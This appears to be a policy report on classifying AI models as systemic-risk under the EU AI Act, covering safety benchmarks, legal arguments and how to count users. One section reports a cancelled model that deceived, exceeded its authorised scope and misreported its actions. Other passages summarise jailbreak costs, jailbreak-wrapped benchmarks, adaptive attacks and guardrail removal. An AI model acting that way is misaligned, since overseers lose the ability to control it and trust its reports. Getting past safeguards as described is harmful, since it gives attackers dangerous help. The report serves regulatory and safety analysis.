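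Finding an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested, including chemical, biological and cyber threats, cost $58, and finding one that worked for cyber alone cost $24. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding an attack cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. These costs are easier to interpret than percentages, but they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

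| Kind of test | Example | A bad result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | ExploitBench | A high score | Whether anyone can get at the ability |
| Propensity | OpenAI's Codex simulation | Many flags | Whether the model could do much damage |
| Safeguards | AI Security Leaderboard | A low price | Whether the answers would help an attacker |

Because of the gaps in the last column, averaging such results into a single "safety score" is a bad idea. GPT-6 Astra has the worst possible result on ExploitBench but fewer misbehaviour flags than its predecessor. An average of the two would hide the ExploitBench result, which matters most to a regulator.

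### Tests for the four main risks

Vanschoren uses the four risks named in the third draft of the Code of Practice, the latest version when the study was written. They are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. The tests the study lists for these risks do not all measure the same kind of thing.

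| Risk | What the study cites | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Meta's CyberSecEval | Ability, propensity and safeguards, in separate parts |
| CBRN | Work at RAND and Anthropic | Ability to help with weapons, and measures to prevent it |
| Harmful manipulation | make-me-pay, OpenDeception | Persuasion and deception in simulated conversations |
| Loss of control | METR's time horizon | General ability to complete long tasks |

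Safety benchmarks cover cyber offence best. CyberSecEval tests offensive skill, the tendency to abuse a code interpreter, and susceptibility to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a web page or document. The study names no CBRN benchmark with public scores, understandably, since publishing questions and answers on the subject could itself be dangerous.

Tests of manipulation are at an early stage. In OpenAI's make-me-pay, one AI tries to persuade another AI to transfer money, and the second AI may be easier or harder to fool than a person. OpenDeception simulates telephone fraud, product promotion and emotional deception, and records how often a model intends to deceive and how often it succeeds. A model could often intend to deceive but rarely succeed. The study also lists ToxiGen under manipulation, although that data set was made for detecting hate speech.

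The oddest choice is the benchmark for loss of control, METR's time horizon, because it measures capability. It is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. This is relevant to the risk, because a model that can't work alone for long can't do much harm alone. But the time horizon doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions or stops when told to. A model with a horizon of 20 hours may do both more reliably than one with a horizon of 20 minutes, and a regulator would need a propensity test to find out. If a regulator used the time horizon as both a safety test and a capability test, it would count the same ability twice.

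### AILuminate and its failure rates

AILuminate is the closest thing to an industry standard, and it mainly measures safeguards. MLCommons, a non-profit association best known for benchmarks of computing speed, developed it with researchers from companies and universities. Vanschoren is one of the project's three chairs, and its many contributors include someone from the AI Office. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *AILuminate*.

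The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts designed to draw out an unacceptable answer in one of 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, privacy and unqualified medical or financial advice. MLCommons reports 12,000 public practice prompts per language and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A group of specially trained language models judges every answer, and people check a small share of the judgments. The score is the percentage of answers judged unacceptable.

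To turn the score into a grade, MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

relative score = violations by the tested system / violations by the reference system

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. The table combines the grading scale with some of the English-language results from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The percentages come from the scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which implies a reference failure rate of about 15.4 percent of prompts. The rate may have been somewhat different for the original chat model results.

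| Grade | Relative score | Share of violating answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | (absolute limit) | Up to 0.1% | None |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 | 0.1 to 7.7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 | 7.7 to 23.1% | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 | 23.1 to 46.3% | Mistral Large 24.11 |
| Poor | Over 3 | Over 46.3% | OLMo 7B |

Vanschoren cites failure rates above 10 percent for many models on AILuminate as evidence that simple benchmarks already reveal important problems. But a 10 percent failure rate is well within AILuminate's "Good" grade. It probably also overstates the number of bad answers, because Ghosh and colleagues tuned the judging models to miss as few violations as possible, which produced many false alarms. This bias affects the grades less than the raw percentages because it also affects the reference system used for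 grading. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the margin of error for one system can span several grades.

A bigger problem for a regulator is that the overall grade mixes grave dangers with minor ones. The prompts are balanced across the hazards, so each category makes up roughly a twelfth of the total. A model that helped with every request about indiscriminate weapons but responded safely to all other prompts would fail on about 8.3 percent and receive a "Good". If it instead failed every prompt on defamation, intellectual property and specialised advice, it would fail on 25 percent and receive only a "Fair". AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, and only those grades could be of much use under Article 51. Of the 12 categories, only indiscriminate weapons clearly corresponds to one of the Code's four risks.

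The grades also assume fairly unsophisticated users. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a second benchmark that wraps the prompts in publicly known jailbreaks and measures how much the share of acceptable answers falls. Of the 39 systems tested, 35 received a lower grade under attack, and six of those fell by two grades. None scored above "Good". The systems are anonymous and all use open-weight models, so the results are evidence about the method and about open models generally, but a regulator could not use them to classify a particular model.

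### Vanschoren's two triggers and two tiers

Vanschoren observes that a very capable model is not necessarily dangerous, while one below the frontier may be. Vanschoren therefore proposes a "dual trigger", with capability benchmarks as one trigger and safety benchmarks as the other.

It is unclear whether a model would need both high capabilities and harmful propensities to be classified as having systemic risk, or only one of them. The final recommendation bases classification on "a combination of" the two, which suggests that a model needs both. But Vanschoren also values safety benchmarks because they can identify dangerous models "regardless of their general intelligence", which would be pointless if a weak model could never qualify.

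| Model | If either trigger is enough | If both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, bad safety results | Systemic-risk model | Systemic-risk model |
| Strong, good safety results | Systemic-risk model | Not |
| Weak, bad safety results | Systemic-risk model | Not |
| Weak, good safety results | Not | Not |

Requiring both high capabilities and poor safety results would conflict with the Act. Under Article 51(1)(a), high-impact capabilities alone are enough, and a delegated act that updates benchmarks probably could not add a second condition to the article. So the proposal works only if either one is enough, and it would then depend on whether the Commission can designate a model with weak capabilities because of its safety results.

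To limit cost, the second part of the proposal would divide testing into two tiers. All general-purpose models would go through a cheap first tier of capability benchmarks and some efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps with simulated users. A model that stayed below the capability threshold and showed no warning signs would normally need no further testing. The others, along with models meant for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis, would go on to a second tier of expensive tests for specific risks. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the thresholds, and the benchmarks would probably need updating every six months.

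Testing in stages is sensible, but the first tier would miss the kind of model that motivates the proposal. Vanschoren's example is a model with unremarkable general scores that could still facilitate a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. The first tier tests for neither, so this model would not be examined further unless it was built for a sensitive field. Short tests of CBRN knowledge and hacking skill would close most of the gap with little extra work. It is also strange to rely on quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, the two areas in which Vanschoren considers testing least developed.

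Placing models in the second tier because of their intended field also fits the Act poorly. The Act already classifies AI systems, such as medical chatbots, by their use. The provider of the underlying model may not know that a hospital is using it.

Safety testing would also need enough staff. FAR.AI needed several hundred thousand prompts to test the safeguards of four models. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Vanschoren suggests shared testing infrastructure and public funding for open benchmarks. Until those exist, the second tier could handle only a few models a year.

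### Whether the Act allows safety tests to count

Vanschoren says Annex XIII includes "benchmarks and evaluations" but omits that point (e) limits them to capabilities. Point (e) still allows tests of dangerous abilities, such as ExploitBench.

The best textual argument for using propensity and safeguards tests comes from recital 111, which, in the version on the AI Act Service Desk, calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". If a propensity test helps to predict that risk, it seems odd to ignore the test. Article 51(1)(b) also lets the Commission designate a model for its "impact", and a model that constantly deceives its users could have a considerable impact.

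The opposing arguments are stronger. The recital describes tools "for the assessment of high-impact capabilities", so capability tests should predict risk, but the recital does not permit other kinds of test. The Commission must judge a model's impact with regard to Annex XIII, which links impact to users. If the Commission could consider whatever seemed relevant, its power under Article 52(4) to update the annex would have little purpose. The Code of Practice, as Vanschoren quotes it, lists "model propensities" as a separate source of risk, which makes it harder to argue that "capabilities" implicitly includes them.

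Under the AI Act's definition, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A tendency that the weakest chatbot shares with the strongest is not specific to those capabilities, even if it is undesirable.

If the Commission designated a model mainly because of a propensity test, the provider would therefore have a good case for challenging the designation in court. It would be safer for the Commission to amend the annex first, adding a point on propensities and indicating which tests count. Even then, it could use the results of propensity tests only to support a finding about capabilities or impact, because it can't change the definition of systemic risk by delegated act.

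Of the safety benchmarks, those that test safeguards are the weakest basis for classification. Under the Commission's guidelines, safeguards already don't count when a provider cites them to avoid classification. It would be inconsistent to ignore good safeguards but count bad ones against the provider. Article 55, which applies after classification, covers whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

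### From a bad result to systemic risk

The law aside, a bad result is evidence of systemic risk only if several other things are true:

1. The test measured the model's behaviour correctly.
2. The model behaves in much the same way outside the test.
3. The behaviour causes serious harm, or gives someone real help in causing it.
4. The harm would be large enough to affect the EU as a whole and could spread through products built on the model.
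5. The risk comes from capabilities that match those of the most advanced models.

Correct measurement is the easiest of these to improve, by using better judges and more prompts. It is harder to establish how a model behaves outside the test, because people who want to cause harm don't use the prompts that contractors wrote for it. But the most important assumption is that the model's answers would really help someone cause harm. Good tests of dangerous ability measure this directly, while propensity and safeguards tests mostly assume it.

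#### A weak model that agrees to everything

OLMo 7B, a small open model from 2024, was the only system to receive a "Poor" grade in the English AILuminate results. Suppose a model like this never refuses anything, and someone asks it for help with a biological weapon. It replies enthusiastically, with some facts from an encyclopedia and several mistakes. AILuminate would count the answer as a violation for its enthusiasm alone, because the benchmark's rule covers any response that enables, encourages or endorses the creation of such weapons.

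A safety benchmark may accurately show that a model answers questions about weapons, and people may get the same answers at home. But this doesn't show systemic risk if the answers don't bring anyone closer to a weapon and the model lacks the required advanced capabilities. Designating such a model would take up a small office's time and impose heavy duties on the model's developer, which may be a university or a non-profit if the model is open.

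A weak model can still do harm. It can encourage someone to commit suicide, and with enough users that could be a serious public health problem. But the case for regulating it would then rest on the number of users and the severity of the harm. The Act's definition of systemic risk was not written for such a case, because it requires high-impact capabilities.

#### A strong model that refuses

GPT-6 Astra is close to the opposite case. It can exploit software better than the benchmark can measure, but the version OpenAI released refuses advanced requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates an attack. The model might do very well on a test of its safeguards through the public interface. A test of ability through the same interface could underestimate the model's ability, because each refusal would count as a failed task.

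A regulator that accepted this result would conclude that one of the most capable hacking models in the world had little hacking ability. MLCommons warns against this kind of inference from its own tests, which it says have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal weaknesses but a good result does not show that a model is safe.

To classify a model, evaluators should test its dangerous abilities on a version without refusals or filters. Such versions already exist for some purposes. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable cyber configurations for vetted customers. Those abilities are therefore in use, even though most customers can't access them. The Commission could ask the provider for the unrestricted version, or use its power to demand access to the weights.

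The two cases suggest that risk depends on a model's ability multiplied by users' access to that ability. If 1,000 would-be attackers consult the weak model, they all get answers, but none of the answers are useful. If the same 1,000 consult the strong model and only one in 100 gets past its safeguards, ten people get expert help. A regulator that looked only at refusal rates, which are 0 percent for the weak model and 99 percent for the strong one, would wrongly judge the weak model to be more dangerous.

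### Safeguards as a way out of the duties

A dual trigger that required both conditions would have the same problem as exempting a model for its safeguards, because the provider would have no duty to maintain them. If the provider relaxed the filter a few months later because it annoyed customers, the model would become dangerous at a time when nobody had to test it. Someone could argue that the law should recognise that safeguards make the strong model safer, but they do so only while the provider keeps them in place.

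Safeguards can change quickly because many of them are separate from the model. Mistral Large received a "Fair" in English by itself and a "Good" with a filter on its output. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so a provider could change the grade by switching the filter on or off. Article 51 classifies the model, but a classification that depended on the filter would have to change whenever the filter did.

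The problem is worse for openly released models. A filter that runs on the developer's servers does not come with the download, and users can train away the refusals built into the weights. A safeguards score for such a model therefore measures only how it behaves when users leave the safeguards in place, which attackers won't do. Vanschoren mentions efforts to test whether models that have been modified to remove their guardrails could enable chemical or biological weapons. Regulators can judge whether an open model poses systemic risk only by using this version of the test.

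FAR.AI's prices show that the public can sometimes reach a version of a closed model that its provider doesn't offer to them, for less than the price of a restaurant meal. Model weights can also be stolen. Providers may still find it unfair to be judged on that version, but classification obliges them to keep doing what a careful provider already does, and it is not a finding of fault. Good safeguards then count in a provider's favour when the Commission checks whether it has reduced the risk.

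### How far the tests can be trusted

Safety benchmarks share the faults of capability benchmarks, such as saturation, contamination and poor elicitation, and have some of their own. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks, including AILuminate, and identified 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision. All 26 carried significant risk in at least one of five areas: coverage, clarity, consistency, correctness and how long the results stay valid. The paper's risk scores depend on expert judgment, and five reviewers who rated the same benchmark agreed only moderately. McGregor also worked on AILuminate, so the criticism doesn't come from an opponent of safety testing.

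#### Coverage

Vanschoren cites a survey that lists 144 safety evaluations, covering social bias, toxic language, power-seeking, flattery and other topics. Most are very narrow, and research has traditionally concentrated on offensive content, whereas the Code of Practice emphasises misuse and security.

AILuminate tests single replies to single prompts, so it can't detect manipulation that builds up over a conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks and found that the success rate of one doesn't predict that of the other. The two rates differed by about 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by about 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but its conclusion is consistent with the limits Ghosh and colleagues describe for AILuminate,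 their own benchmark.

Tests with fixed prompts also understate the risk from an attacker who adapts. In a preliminary study described by Ghosh and colleagues, the company PRISM Eval improved its prompts automatically, raising their success rate from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked against one system often did poorly against another, so a standard list of attacks may compare systems unfairly as well as being too easy to withstand.

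MLCommons offers the safety test in English, French and Chinese, so it covers only two of the EU's 24 official languages. A model's grade can also differ between languages. The small model Gemma 2 9B was graded "Very Good" in English and "Good" in French. Participation is voluntary, and the French results omit models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because the providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave their results out.

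#### Tests written or marked by models

Many safety tests consist of questions written by a language model, which is a quick and cheap way to produce them. Vanschoren warns that such questions can be unreliable, citing work by Hobbhahn, the lead author of the JRC study on capability benchmarks. If the questions are ambiguous or repetitive, a test with thousands of them may measure little more than a test with fifty, but the large number makes the result look precise.

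AILuminate avoids this by paying people to write its prompts, but it uses models as judges. The judges were trained on sample answers, each labelled by a majority vote of three people. MLCommons keeps the details of the judges secret so that no developer can build them into a product and get a perfect score. This protects well against gaming, but it would be awkward for a legal decision, because a provider could not find out why the judges had classified an answer as a violation.

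#### Safety scores that follow capability

The influential 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, compared safety benchmarks with general capability. It summarised each model's capability as a principal component, much as Hobbhahn and colleagues later did, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

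Cisco's 2026 report repeats the finding, but the finding doesn't apply equally to all three kinds of test. Scores on tests of dangerous ability should rise with general capability, since a model that is better at programming is usually also better at hacking. For most models, these tests would therefore confirm what the capability score already suggests. They would be most useful for a model with an unusual profile, such as one with special training in biology.

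Safeguards are less closely correlated with capability. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from FAR.AI compares models' resistance in an attack competition with their scores on the science test GPQA. More capable models did only modestly better, and the speaker attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to effort and investment. AILuminate grades don't closely follow capability either. Llama 3.1 has the same grade with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion, and Gemma 2 9B did better than GPT-4o, a far more capable model.

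A safeguards score therefore adds information that a capability score lacks, but mostly about how much effort the developer has put into safeguards. Where safety scores rise with capability, a separate trigger based on bad safety scores would mainly catch the weakest models, which the capability trigger leaves out for good reason.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

Propensity tests can still decide whether a company releases a model, as OpenAI showed in September 2026. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest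 AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported what it had done.

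No capability benchmark would have revealed this, and a higher score might have made the model look more attractive. The case supports Vanschoren's view that propensity needs its own tests, but it is much weaker support for using such tests to classify models. OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model, and could compare it with a predecessor it knew well and had tested in the same way. The Commission would have to judge models from different companies, with different tools and monitors, against a common threshold, and no threshold has been set.

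The tests would probably not have changed the classification, because a more capable successor to GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly have counted as a systemic-risk model, however honest it was. The evaluations determined whether the model was fit to release. For a systemic-risk model, that question falls under the testing and risk reduction that Article 55 requires.

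## Counting the users of a model

Points (f) and (g) of Annex XIII, on reach and registered end-users, concern how widely people and businesses use a model. The same model can have a few thousand users or several million, depending on how "user" is defined and who does the counting.

### What the Act says about users

The Act does not define "reach" or the two kinds of registered user. Recital 111, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, mentions the "number of business and end users" without requiring registration. A strict count of registered users leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot without logging in and includes people who opened an account years ago and never came back. The annex does not specify how recently someone must have used the model to be counted.

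The presumption in point (f) applies once a company has "made available" the model to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, whether or not they use it. Taken literally, this wording means a model could meet the threshold on the day a cloud company with that many European business customers adds it to its catalogue.

The figure of 10,000 probably comes from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online "gatekeepers". That Act sets thresholds of 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users. A business user acts in a commercial or professional capacity and uses the service to provide goods or services to end users. All other users are end users. Under the Act's annex, companies count each end user once a month and each business account once a year. They start from logged-in users and add an estimate of the others from IP addresses,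 cookies or similar identifiers.

Under the Digital Markets Act's definitions, a company that builds a travel app on a model would be a business user, and a company whose staff only write internal memos with it would be an end user. Both might be "registered business users" under the AI Act, since both have business accounts. A threshold of ten thousand is much easier to reach if companies with chatbot subscriptions count than if only companies that build products on the model do. The Digital Markets Act's definitions do not apply to the AI Act, but the Commission could borrow them when it updates Annex XIII.

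### People who interact directly with a model

The JRC study *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by providing an input to which it responds. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers who send requests from a program. It excludes people who only see an AI-generated picture in an advertisement, because otherwise every internet user would count towards the reach of the major models and the number would be useless.

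The two approaches give different answers in some awkward cases.

| Case | Registered users, as in Annex XIII | Direct interaction, as in the JRC study |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of AI-written news | Not a user | Not a user |
| Employee using a company tool | Unclear, as the employer may hold the only account | A user |
| Person running an open model at home | Probably not a user | Fits the definition, but the study leaves private use out |
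| Autonomous agent making calls | The account holder is the user | The account holder is normally the user |

If five journalists at a newspaper write with a model and a million people read the result, both approaches count only the five journalists as users. This keeps the number manageable, but it fits poorly with the study's main concern that a widely used model can gradually influence what people believe. The model could do this through slanted articles as well as through slanted chats.

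Whether employees count as users affects the total more. Suppose a bank gives 20,000 staff a chat tool that runs on another company's model. The bank is one registered business user of that company, but it is unclear whether its staff count as registered end-users when they log in only to the bank's own system. Röttger and colleagues include private tools like this, so they would count every employee who uses the tool.

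They leave out people who run a model solely for their own use. They don't expect such use to add much to totals in the millions, and they consider it unrealistic to make individuals report it. Their expectation is probably right for large models, which need expensive hardware. It is less certain for a small open model that runs on an ordinary laptop, and nobody has the records to check.

Agents are the hardest to include in a count of users. An agent that sends 50,000 requests a day through its owner's account counts as one user, the same as a person who asks for a recipe twice a week. If a company gave 1,000 agents an account each, they would count as 1,000 users, even if only one person had set them up. The regulator could tell providers to leave out automated accounts, but then the count would miss activity that may matter a great deal. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announces agents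 that can take on "ongoing responsibilities", so the number of people using a model is becoming a poorer guide to how much it does. The Commission would have to consider such agents mainly under point (e), on capabilities.

Another new product falls on the boundary of the JRC definition. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the same event, describes a service in which OpenAI's Luna model picks one of several preset options in a fraction of a second. If a shop used it to choose which offer to display, the customer would be like someone whose email passes through a spam filter, which the study treats as indirect exposure. But if the customer typed a complaint and Luna chose the department to handle it, the customer would have provided an input and the model would have responded to it, without the customer knowing that a model was involved.

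### What companies would count

Röttger and colleagues propose three ways to count users, depending on how people access the model. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to the model.

| Access | What the company counts | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Website or app with login | Registered users who send more than N requests to the model in a period T | Few errors, as one account is usually one person |
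| Website or app without login | IP addresses that send more than N requests in the period | One person may use several addresses, and an office may share one |
| API | Customers who make more than N requests in the period | One customer may serve millions of people |

One proposal is to count the people who use a model at least N times in a month. N should be higher than 1, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. The companies that host the models probably track most of this data already and can restrict the figures to the EU fairly easily, although a virtual private network can make a user appear to be in another country.

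For APIs, the study considers and rejects two alternatives: counting API keys and counting requests. An API key, the password a program uses to identify itself, isn't tied to a particular model, and one customer may have dozens. A single customer can also send millions of requests. Both are therefore poor measures of the number of customers, but the number of requests would be more informative about how much a model is used, including by agents, and the Commission could ask for it alongside the number of users.

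Röttger and colleagues assume that the regulator knows nothing about the content of the conversations, so the counts do not distinguish between uses. A person who asks a model how to vote and a person who asks it to correct commas each count once.

### Why downloads and surveys are poor substitutes

Only the companies that host a model can produce these counts. Röttger and colleagues consider several public measures as substitutes and reject them all: downloads from Hugging Face (the main site for sharing open models), Google searches for the model's name, likes, stars on the programming site GitHub, social media mentions, academic citations, forum discussions and news coverage.

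The main argument against using figures such as downloads and forum activity is that they measure popularity, not use. A downloaded model may sit unused on a student's hard disk or power an app with a million users. The regulator also needs to know when a model's use in the EU rises above a threshold and when it falls below it again, but a cumulative total of downloads never falls. Closed models have no downloads. A company could also inflate or suppress some of the figures, for example by organising activity on a forum.

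Surveys do not require companies to cooperate, but respondents rarely know which model they use. They may know that they use ChatGPT, but not which model version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, produces the answers. Surveys would also be expensive, because the regulator would have to repeat them often, perhaps every month, with large samples in all member states.

A survey would need a large sample to estimate a model's number of users accurately. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so if a model had one million users there, a random sample of 10,000 people would include about 22 of them. Chance could easily make that 13 or 31, which would give estimates of about 600,000 or 1.4 million users. To reduce the margin of error to a tenth of the estimate, the survey would need roughly 170,000 people.

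Röttger and colleagues accept that surveys can give reasonable estimates for whole products or families of models. The Commission could therefore use surveys to check whether a company's reported figures are plausible, even if it couldn't base a classification on them.

### An app with two million users

Counting API customers can understate how many people use a model. Suppose a regulator takes reach into account above one million users. In one month, a developer has 3,000 API customers in the EU, and another 500,000 people use the same model through the developer's own chatbot. One of the API customers runs a language-learning app in which two million people practise conversation with the model. Counting that app as one user gives a total of 503,000, which is below the threshold even though at least two million people use the model.

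| What the regulator adds up | Users |
|---|---|
| The developer's API customers | 3,000 |
| API customers and chatbot users | 503,000 |
| API customers, chatbot users and app users | 2,503,000 |

The developer sees the app as a single customer, so even if it reported everything it knew, the total would be about half the threshold. Röttger and colleagues solve this by making every company that offers access to a model report its own users. The regulator then adds up the reports for each model. The app company's report includes the two million users if they use the conversation feature. People who open the app only to learn vocabulary from fixed lists do not interact with the model and should not count.

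The total is now too high, however. It includes the app company once as an API customer, on top of its users. Suppose also that 1,000 of the API customers use the developer's chatbot as well, and that 200,000 people use both the chatbot and the app. The real number of users is

2,503,000 − 1 − 1,000 − 200,000 = 2,301,999

so the reported total is about 9 percent too high. Röttger and colleagues expect the effect of double counting to be negligible, and here it doesn't change the outcome.

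Overlap between apps' users could affect whether a model used by many small apps passes the threshold of one million users. If ten apps each reported 300,000 users, the total would be three million, but the model would have only 300,000 users if they were all the same people. Without tracking individuals across apps, the regulator knows only that the real figure is between the largest single report and the sum of all of them. The overlap doesn't matter if both of these figures are above one million, but in this example they are on opposite sides of the threshold. A survey could help because people can say which apps they use even if they don't know which model is behind them.

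赛博禅心 reports that people can now sign in to the products of 16 partner companies with their ChatGPT accounts and use their existing ChatGPT allowance there. OpenAI and the partner would each count the same person as a registered user, which is a new kind of overlap. OpenAI could remove the duplicates in this case because it recognises the account.

### Two thresholds and a trial period

Röttger and colleagues propose a reporting threshold based on how many people use any general-purpose model through a company, because requiring monthly reports from every start-up with a chatbot on its website would be unreasonable. They expect the threshold to be in the thousands of users, so hundreds of companies would have to report. They prefer this to a threshold based on staff or revenue because a very small company can have many users. A company that crossed the threshold would keep reporting until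 it could show that its user count had fallen below it.

Every month, the company would upload its report as a simple file with a row for each model and a column for each of the three counts. The regulator would add up the figures and compare them with a second threshold, above which reach becomes relevant to a model's classification. Röttger and colleagues do not give an exact number, but suggest that the threshold should capture only the most widely used models, perhaps those with millions of users.

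The thresholds affect each other. If companies had to report only above 5,000 users, a model that 400 companies offered to 4,000 people each would have up to 1.6 million users, none of whom would appear in a report. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large companies to account for most use. If so, the regulator could set the reporting threshold to cover, say, 90 percent of users or the 100 largest companies. This should work well for models like OpenAI's, but an open model that hundreds of small firms run on their own servers is more likely to go unnoticed.

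Nobody can set either threshold properly yet, because little public information exists on how many companies offer each model and how many people use it in the EU. The study therefore suggests that companies start reporting these figures several months before the regulator fixes the thresholds and attaches duties to them. This trial period would show how many models each possible threshold would include and reveal practical problems, such as app companies not knowing which model version their supplier uses.

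Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act permits any of this. They use "provider" for any company that makes a model available to users, but in the Act it means the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Commission can request information from model providers in the Act's sense. But in the example above, the company with the decisive user figure only runs a language app, and the Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not require such companies to report monthly user numbers. A voluntary scheme, or a contract in which the developer requires its largest API customers to report to it, would be easier to introduce than a general obligation, but would probably miss many users of open models, whose developers often have no contract with the companies that run them.

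### Which model did they use?

The AI Act classifies models, so even a company with perfect records of who uses its products has to divide those users among its models. A single product may send an easy question to a small model and a hard one to a large model without telling the user.

Suppose a chatbot has ten million users who each send 40 requests a month, and the software passes a random 5 percent of requests to its largest model. If one request is enough to count someone as a user of that model, it has about 8.7 million users that month. If only people who had more than five requests passed to it count, it has about 140,000. The minimum number of requests can therefore determine whether the model is counted as having millions of users.

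The first figure seems too high, since the average person received only two answers from the large model. The second is too low if the concern is the model's total influence, because the model gave 20 million answers in all. A regulator could avoid the problem by applying N to the product as a whole and dividing each user among the models in proportion to the requests each model answers. The large model would then have the equivalent of 500,000 users. This measure is less intuitive than counting people, but it doesn't change abruptly when a company adjusts how it distributes requests.

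New versions cause a similar problem. If a company moved six million users from one version to the next in the middle of a month, all six million might be counted for both versions that month. If it moved them gradually over a year, each version might stay below a threshold that the two together exceeded. The Commission could prevent both errors by counting closely related versions together, although it would need a rule for deciding when a modified model has become a new one.

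### How the Digital Services Act counts users

The EU already classifies companies by their number of users under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms and search engines. It can designate services with an average of at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU as "very large", which gives them extra duties. The DSA applies to services, so counting their users doesn't require knowing which models they run on.

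It also requires companies to publish their average number of monthly users over the previous six months, and to update the figure at least every six months. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) give its staff's non-binding view of how to count users. A user of a search engine is someone who submits a query and sees results. On a platform such as a social network, anyone who sees the content counts. Users don't have to register. Companies should avoid double counting where possible, but must not track people for this purpose. They may leave out bots if they can identify them.

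These rules would settle several questions that Annex XIII leaves open. They also show that it is possible to count readers on the company's own website. Counting becomes impractical when a model's text spreads to other people's websites, and Röttger and colleagues had this situation in mind when they excluded indirect exposure.

#### ChatGPT's numbers

OpenAI publishes a user figure for ChatGPT's search function under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The earliest two figures in the table come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Euronews (2025), the fourth from Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), and the latest from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

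| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | About 120 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

ChatGPT search therefore had well over 45 million users by the autumn of 2025. A Commission spokesperson told journalists in October 2025 that an assessment had begun. Ten months later, on 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the Commission. This delay is workable for a service because the service will still exist at the end of the process. Many AI models would have lost most of their users to a successor by then, so a designation based on number of users would need to happen faster or also cover the successor.

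The figure leaves out some of ChatGPT's users, because the chatbot can also answer without searching the web (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and commentators differ on what the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that it covers information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine find that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two, and think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system".

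Like the DSA, the JRC scheme would rely on user numbers that companies declare. A company near a threshold has a reason to choose the counting method that gives the lowest number. Under the DSA, the Commission can use other data if it first hears the company's views, and it would need a similar power for models. The Digital Markets Act requires companies to explain their method and any risk of over- or undercounting. A similar rule for models would make it easier to spot a method chosen to keep the count low.

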